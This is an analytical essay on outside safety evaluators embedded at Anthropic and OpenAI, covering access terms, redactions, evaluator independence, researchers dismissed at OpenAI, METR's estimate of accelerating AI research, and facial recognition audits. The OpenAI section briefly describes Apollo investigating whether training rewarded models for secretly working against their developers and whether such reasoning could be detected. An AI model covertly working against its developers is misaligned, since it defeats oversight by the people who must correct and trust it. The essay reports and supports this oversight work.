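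Developers also had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, got the companies' approval, and then wrote the public version.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

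Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said that its past evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but it also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

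The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry about leaks has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

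But banning assessors from working for two companies could make them more dependent. An assessor with only one developer to study has more to lose if that developer drops it, and it can't compare practices across companies. A ban that applied only to individual staff would do less harm, at least for an organisation large enough to run separate teams.

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone has spelled it out. By then, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

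METR published its own proposals on 14 October. According to Reuters, it wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let the public know about redactions and limits on access. Its approach includes a right to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether the findings depend significantly on the redacted material. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted roughly the access to code and computing infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have.

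These conditions meet the companies' main concern, because METR's staff would still see secrets that are kept from the public. They would also make it harder for a company to influence a report quietly, because METR could tell readers where the company had intervened. But if a developer rejects the conditions, METR can only refuse to work with it, and would then learn nothing about that developer's unreleased models.

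### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic announced its own terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does, because it can't publish everything that bears on safety. It plans to sort evaluators into tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
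- In the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- In the third tier, they have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second tier.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*,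 which relays a TechCrunch report.

The terms on redaction are less clear. Anthropic's October announcement describes "narrowly defined" redactions. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information in that post, which Anthropic used to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The two descriptions may apply to different work. If they apply to the same work, the October promise limits redaction less than it seemed to.

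SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights afterwards. A trial period is reasonable when neither side knows the other well. But SecureBio has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to move it up a tier, and that dependence could soften its report. Anthropic could avoid this by deciding on SecureBio's access before reading the review, or by basing the decision only on how SecureBio handles confidential material.

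Anthropic also lists independence among the qualities it looks for in an evaluator, and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder to meet because METR does this work on Anthropic's machines, in Anthropic's offices, for as long as Anthropic agrees.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks. Amodei first suggested this comparison a month before the agreement, and Gyges (2026) rejected it at the time in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR, and that METR's staff are too close socially to people at AI companies. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing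 someone they had lived with or dated.

Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's employer can punish the bank, but METR has neither advantage. Still, the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all goes too far. METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access five months later. In November METR used that access to criticise the company again. So METR didn't lose its role by criticising Anthropic, at least in this case. Anthropic had publicly named METR as an example of the evaluators it wanted, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing, and a less famous assessor wouldn't have that protection.

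### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, sets a different task for each of the company's four outside assessors.

Apollo's team will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers and whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour. It will also examine whether the behaviour has happened during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a risk to its intellectual property.

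METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce has the most detailed public terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They will see raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from past training and testing. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure is a good way to reveal a developer's control over access, though it doesn't reduce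 that control.

Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. This is a large exception because the public has no other way to test them. Transluce's unredacted findings, including the results it can't publish, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company.

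Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to assessment. It will analyse the inside of models during training so that OpenAI's researchers can find and fix problems, and it will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

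The table compares these arrangements with METR's agreement at Anthropic. A dash marks a gap in the comparison, and the assessor may still face restrictions there.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None, under METR's general policy | – |
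| Staff approval | – | – | OpenAI approves each person | – | – |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Internal workings of models during training |
| Employee interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved staff | – | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
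| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models | – | Some findings as the work proceeds |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, by Anthropic's account | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – | – |
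| Appeal | METR can object in public | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the Foundation's board | – | – |

If an employee tells Apollo something important in an interview, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee who knows about a skipped test can't get that fact into the report unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence.

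### "Employee-like access"

The November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised on 12 September, matching a pledge Anthropic had just made. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI wrote that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and that METR's first assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

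Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee would have both kinds of access. She thinks interviews are important because staff can tell an assessor what it has overlooked.

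OpenAI's explanation is that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

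This explanation has some merit. An assessor with a specific question may learn more from the right training records than from thousands of messages, and a short pilot is a sensible way to find out what works. OpenAI has also chosen respected assessors and given some of them access to material that outsiders rarely see. But a lack of industry standards doesn't explain why OpenAI signed weaker terms than Anthropic had offered METR a month earlier. If six outsiders can work safely with employee-like access at Anthropic, OpenAI needs a more specific reason for refusing it.

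Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI wouldn't decide so much of what assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. Different terms can be justified, since Apollo and Goodfire do different jobs. OpenAI's control over who takes part is harder to defend. For example, the company can screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. Someone should do that screening, but preferably not the company under review.

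thezvi welcomed the programme and its choice of partners, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. He also noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. The pilots may yet lead to the access that Altman promised, but so far OpenAI has committed itself only to the weaker version.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is of little use to outside assessors if employees are afraid to talk. At the start of October, while OpenAI was negotiating with assessors, it dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang from its safety teams. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

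Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and without details, was the way he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He suspected that the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

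Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It says a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It also told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

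Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and employers often have legal reasons not to. OpenAI and the three former employees each have an obvious interest in their own version. If the three did mishandle secrets, OpenAI could have dismissed them and still supported outside assessment, which depends on people keeping secrets.

Either way, current employees know that two colleagues who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, and that both say they never learned exactly what they had done wrong. If employees now tell assessors less, the assessors might not notice, because people rarely say when they are holding something back.

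In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and that only actions that require the company to give something up can reassure its staff. He suggests that clear and sensible rules for employees would be an early test.

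OpenAI's November protocols include rules for discussions between employees and assessors, and Apollo's terms show how restrictive such rules can be. Employees on Apollo's approved list can now speak safely without having to guess where the limits are. Other employees can approach Apollo, but Apollo must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That offers little reassurance to employees whose concerns are about their own managers. METR's condition of private interviews would suit such employees much better.

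### How to test whether access buys leniency

An experiment like Gujarat's could measure how much dependence affects AI assessments. A body independent of the developers would keep a list of qualified assessors and assign them to some safety claims by lottery. A developer could object to an assessor only for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest. Developers would choose the assessors for other claims, as they do now. A common fund of the kind Koivula and Tlaie propose could pay for both groups, so that any difference in the results would come from who chose the assessor, not who paid.

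That design would still leave out the pressure on assessors to please the developer so that they keep their access. To measure it, the organisers could choose some assessors by lottery and guarantee them two more years of access whatever they reported, while the others would need the developer to renew theirs. If the assessors with guaranteed access found more real problems, the likely reason would be that the others feared losing access.

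The organisers would need back-checks, in which a second team with the same access re-examines a random sample of the claims. Counting criticisms wouldn't be enough, because a harsh report isn't necessarily accurate. The second team should have no future business with the developer. It could look for problems that the first assessor missed or played down, and for criticisms that were wrong.

The main obstacle is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants. The organisers would therefore have to randomise individual claims instead of companies. Apollo is examining four claims at OpenAI alone, so several developers could supply a few dozen over some years. But the claims wouldn't be fully separate, because an assessor who annoyed a developer over one might get less help with the next.

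Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the state assigned auditors by lottery for some of them and let developers choose auditors for the rest, it might be able to compare the results without requiring extra audits.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the companies' treatment of critical assessors will provide weaker evidence. Transluce will list the requests OpenAI refused, and Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after reading its review. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to begin a broader assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027. They will be negotiating the details at about the time Transluce is writing up its findings from the first assessment.

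## Can the public rely on findings when the evidence is withheld?

Anyone can download one of DeepSeek's models and test it again to check METR's results, but outsiders can't repeat METR's work inside Anthropic because it relies on confidential records. A company that shows assessors more of its secrets usually wants more control over what they publish, so the best-informed assessments can be the hardest to check.

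Readers sometimes lose little when evidence is withheld. METR looked at the risks from AI agents inside four companies in February and March 2026. It stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR couldn't say the same about its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

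METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from using AI in the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

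thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of topics that the two sides had agreed in advance and that left out the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often and collected data for it. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information even from METR.

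Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, which METR did mostly for data analysis. One METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check by METR of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did this midway through the check, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that the question went unanswered. The cancellation was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress on capabilities during the same eleven weeks.

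### What "twice as fast" means

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. At the later rate, a year would bring roughly as much progress as two years did before. The figure compares rates of improvement, so it doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable.

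| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for that estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Estimates when METR analysed the scores in other ways |
| 1.4 times | Estimate when METR included models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's overall judgement: it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near either end |
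| About 80% | METR's guess at how much of the current acceleration is due to AI |

The confidence interval reflects the statistical uncertainty in one analysis of the scores. METR's other analyses gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly triple the pace).

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide to its progress.

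Access to unreleased models also affected the estimate. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The change isn't dramatic, since the earlier figure is well inside METR's confidence interval. But thezvi argues that the new models matter more than this suggests, because with only the public models, someone could still claim that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. If Anthropic releases the new models, outsiders can test that claim by running benchmarks on them.

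The 80% figure is much less certain than the benchmark estimate. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also heard that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet make the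 most important contributions to training by itself.

METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI mostly covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate models' improvement at other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

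### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore get an overall estimate for Anthropic's models but none for the separate stages of training.

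METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but readers can't examine most of its reasons. This finding is one of METR's most worrying, and METR wasn't confident in it. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions. It summarised the redactions at the top of its post and included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the withheld information, and that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than it considered ideal, given the importance of the questions.

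METR's past expectations give readers some reason to trust that judgement. It had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder as it advances and depends on growth in computing power. So the confidential evidence seems to have changed some minds. However, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the post's opening, reports that most but not all of the staff who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

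thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR's description of the evidence is more cautious. It said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Evidence can be highly informative and still leave experts divided.

The public can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models were improving faster on benchmarks, because all of METR's reported estimates were above one. It has much less reason to be confident about the 80% figure or the lack of bottlenecks, because for those it depends almost entirely on METR. Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions adds only a little support, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

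### Can experts simply report a verdict?

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this kind of reliance is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. She therefore worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it.

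An investor who never sees a company's receipts can still learn something from an auditor's opinion, because the auditor followed known accounting rules. No comparable rules exist for deciding how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, so two careful experts could disagree about the same records. A reader who sees only one expert's conclusion wouldn't know of the disagreement.

Withholding evidence is a problem for the plan by Brundage and colleagues, in which auditors inspect confidential records and publish their conclusions. The plan works best for factual questions, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. For questions of interpretation, the public needs either more of the evidence or interpretations from more than one auditor.

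### Anthropic's reasons for withholding the evidence

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he called this a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still assessing it.

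The second reason is serious. If a method of using AI has doubled the pace of research, publishing it would help every competitor, including the most reckless. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to which redaction. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by labelling each redaction as made for safety, commercial secrecy or both, and METR could then say whether it agreed.

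McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. This could fill some gaps. Cotra said in a comment quoted by thezvi that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The withheld evidence may therefore help to show whether Anthropic has reached one of its own limits, and readers would want someone other than Anthropic to make the final judgment on that.

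Later assessments may reveal more. McCandlish said this project began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and is separate from it, so the narrower redaction terms the company announced in October may not have applied to the project.

### Anthropic's reply to Parliament

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, was already looking into AI when METR's report came out. It had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. The committee planned to examine whether companies should have to submit models to independent tests before release, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. It had told the companies that trust was the core issue it had found.

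On 27 November Byrne wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026). White repeated that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, so Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White conceded that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and pointed to Dario Amodei's new essay on AI legislation as a sign that the company takes the issue seriously.

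Anthropic gave the committee the same reasons it had given the public. But publishing a research method online gives it to every competitor, whereas a few members of Parliament could read it in confidence. White's letter doesn't discuss that possibility. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, and most politicians would need help to interpret the data. Even so, METR saw the evidence only because Anthropic invited it to, and the company could turn down an elected committee that asked for the same material.

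A legislature with the power to compel disclosure could obtain the withheld evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. Congress would still need independent experts to explain the documents.

### Other ways to check withheld evidence

Several arrangements could give the public more reason to trust a redacted report without publishing the secrets in it.

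| Remedy | Who newly sees the evidence | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full report to a board committee | People who oversee the company | The company's overseers can't later claim that they didn't know |
| Full report to a regulator | Public officials | Someone outside the company knows about the danger and may be able to act |
| Second cleared reviewer | Another team of experts | The conclusion doesn't depend on one team's judgement |
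| Formal attestation | Nobody | The company has made a specific statement that others may later prove false |
| Public objection | Nobody | The assessor thinks the company has removed too much |

OpenAI will send Transluce's unredacted findings to a committee of its foundation's board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It hadn't requested one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders gain little from an overseer that doesn't use its powers. Board members may also be reluctant to damage the company they oversee.

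A regulator is a better recipient because it doesn't share the company's commercial interests. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents to check whether a developer is complying with the AI Act, though it is unclear whether this power covers a report like METR's. If the regulator read the full report and did nothing, the public would still have to guess whether it had found the risk acceptable or had lacked the power or the will to act.

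In October 2025, METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage report. Its review of the next report, in March 2026, included a synopsis of what Anthropic had redacted from the public version. No comparable outside review of METR's own November assessment has appeared.

A second team could read the 100-page report and the data behind it, and say whether a competent expert could reach a clearly different conclusion. This would be especially useful for the November assessment, because METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Someone other than Anthropic or METR should choose the team, preferably from outside their social circle. Anthropic's reasons for redaction are a weak objection to a second review, because one more small team under the same confidentiality rules would add little risk of a leak. The second team would still depend on Anthropic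 for its data, so it could miss anything the company had also kept from METR.

Attestation can help with that last problem. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that its measurements of the model's capabilities weren't misleading. Anthropic could likewise state formally that it had given METR all the relevant data apart from listed exceptions, and that no redaction hid evidence against METR's conclusions. Outsiders would still have to trust the company on this, but a specific false statement is easier to expose and punish than a vague impression of openness, particularly if employees can report it safely.

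Public objection burdens a company the least. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that under the October terms, METR can question Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they hide. But an assessor that doesn't object may be satisfied or may be protecting its access. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Assessors could avoid some of this ambiguity by stating in every report whether the hidden evidence mattered to their conclusions, as METR did in May and November. Readers would then notice if the statement was missing.

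Companies could also set an end date for their redactions. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026 will probably be worth less to competitors in a few years. If Anthropic published them then, outsiders could check how well METR had interpreted the evidence and decide how much to trust its later reports.

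## Does outside scrutiny widen or narrow the debate about deployment?

Even an assessor with full access and no redactions could close down a debate, in Andy Stirling's sense, by leaving the public to argue about a model's score instead of whether to release it. Another assessor could open the debate up by revealing a danger that nobody had discussed. To tell which effect a piece of scrutiny had, a reader can compare the argument before it with the argument afterwards:

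- Did people start discussing a harm they had ignored?
- Did delay, restriction or refusal become a serious option, or were people still choosing only how to go ahead?
- Did anyone new gain a say, such as a court, a legislature or the people the system affects?
- Did one measurement come to stand for the whole decision?

A single good measurement can settle a dispute about facts, but it does harm when people take it as the answer to whether anyone should use the system at all.

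A reader also has to check that the scrutiny caused the change, because a company that stops selling a product after a critical report may have had other reasons. The report is a more likely cause if the company fixed exactly what it criticised, or if similar companies that weren't criticised made no changes. The best evidence comes from facial recognition, because outsiders tested it years ago and the consequences have had time to appear.

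### Two error rates for London's cameras

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned people walking past, and software compared their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software found a likely match, it alerted officers, who decided whether to stop the person.

London's Metropolitan Police let two researchers from the University of Essex, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, observe its last six trials of live facial recognition. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) counted 42 alerts they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Officers checked the identities of the remaining 22 and found that the software had been right about eight and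 wrong about 14.

The police gave a very different figure, an error rate of about one in a thousand. They divided false alerts by faces scanned, while Fussey and Murray divided verified matches by alerts.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 19% correct | 8 verified matches out of 42 alerts | How often did an alert lead to a verified match? |
| 36% correct | 8 verified matches out of 22 identity checks | When officers checked someone's identity, how often was the software right? |
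| About 0.1% wrong | False alerts out of all faces scanned | How likely was a passer-by to trigger a false alert? |

Suppose the cameras scanned 34,000 people and raised 42 alerts, 34 of them false. One person in a thousand would have triggered a false alert, as the police said, yet 81% of the alerts would have been false. Both figures can be true because hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watchlist. A tiny error rate among thousands of other people can still produce more alerts than the few wanted people do. (The crowd size is only an illustration, and the police figure may not cover exactly the same six trials.)

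The police figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras, and the Essex figure to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. The Essex figure is a minimum because four people got away. If all four were on the watchlist, 12 of the 42 alerts were correct, or 29%. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

The newspapers mostly reported the error rates, but much of Fussey and Murray's report was about whether the trials were lawful and how the police ran them. They thought a court might well find the trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorised them. They found out-of-date entries on the watchlists and saw officers treat people who avoided the cameras as suspicious. They also criticised the police for concentrating on how well the technology worked and paying too little attention to whether it was useful or justified. They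 wanted the trials to stop until the police had dealt with these problems.

So the report added risks and an option to the debate. The police didn't take that option, and in January 2020, six months after the report appeared, they announced that they would start using the cameras in regular operations.

### What better accuracy settled

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, later tested the software more thoroughly. For its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), it had about 400 volunteers mix with the public and walk past police cameras. Because NPL knew which volunteers were on the test watchlist, it could count how many of them the software missed, which nobody could do from ordinary alerts.

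The software scores how similar two faces are, and the police choose the minimum score that raises an alert. With the minimum set at 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers it should have. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 people on it, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at 0.6, but at lower settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. The Metropolitan Police said it would use 0.6 or higher. Fussey has objected that NPL saw too few false matches at 0.6 to support strong claims of fairness.

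According to the force's own figures, its error rate has since fallen, both per face scanned and per alert. Its annual report for the year to September 2025 recorded more than 3.1 million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts, or about one false alert for every 310,000 faces and one for every 208 alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying, although the number is too small to prove much.

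Police now use facial recognition cameras far more. The Metropolitan Police deployed them 203 times that year and made 962 arrests as a result. In January 2026 the British government announced it would increase the number of facial recognition vans for police in England and Wales from 10 to 50.

Anyone who opposed the cameras only because they made mistakes now has a weaker case, but someone who objects to the police scanning three million faces to make fewer than a thousand arrests can make the same argument as in 2019. Courts and ministers have kept that debate going. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used similar cameras unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In December 2025 the government began a public consultation on a specific law for facial recognition. Fussey and Murray had raised the legal problem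 early, but a man whom the Welsh cameras had scanned brought the case that led to the 2020 ruling.

Even a test of accuracy can reopen a debate if it shows that someone has a choice to make. NPL also tested the software that British police use to search stored photographs. At one setting, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had ordered a stricter setting after learning of the problem, then reversed the order because forces complained of losing leads. Given NPL's figures, the police had to decide how many false matches they would accept, and for whom, in return for more leads.

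### *Gender Shades* and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, a Chinese product. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by sex and skin tone, and compared the programs' error rates across those groups.

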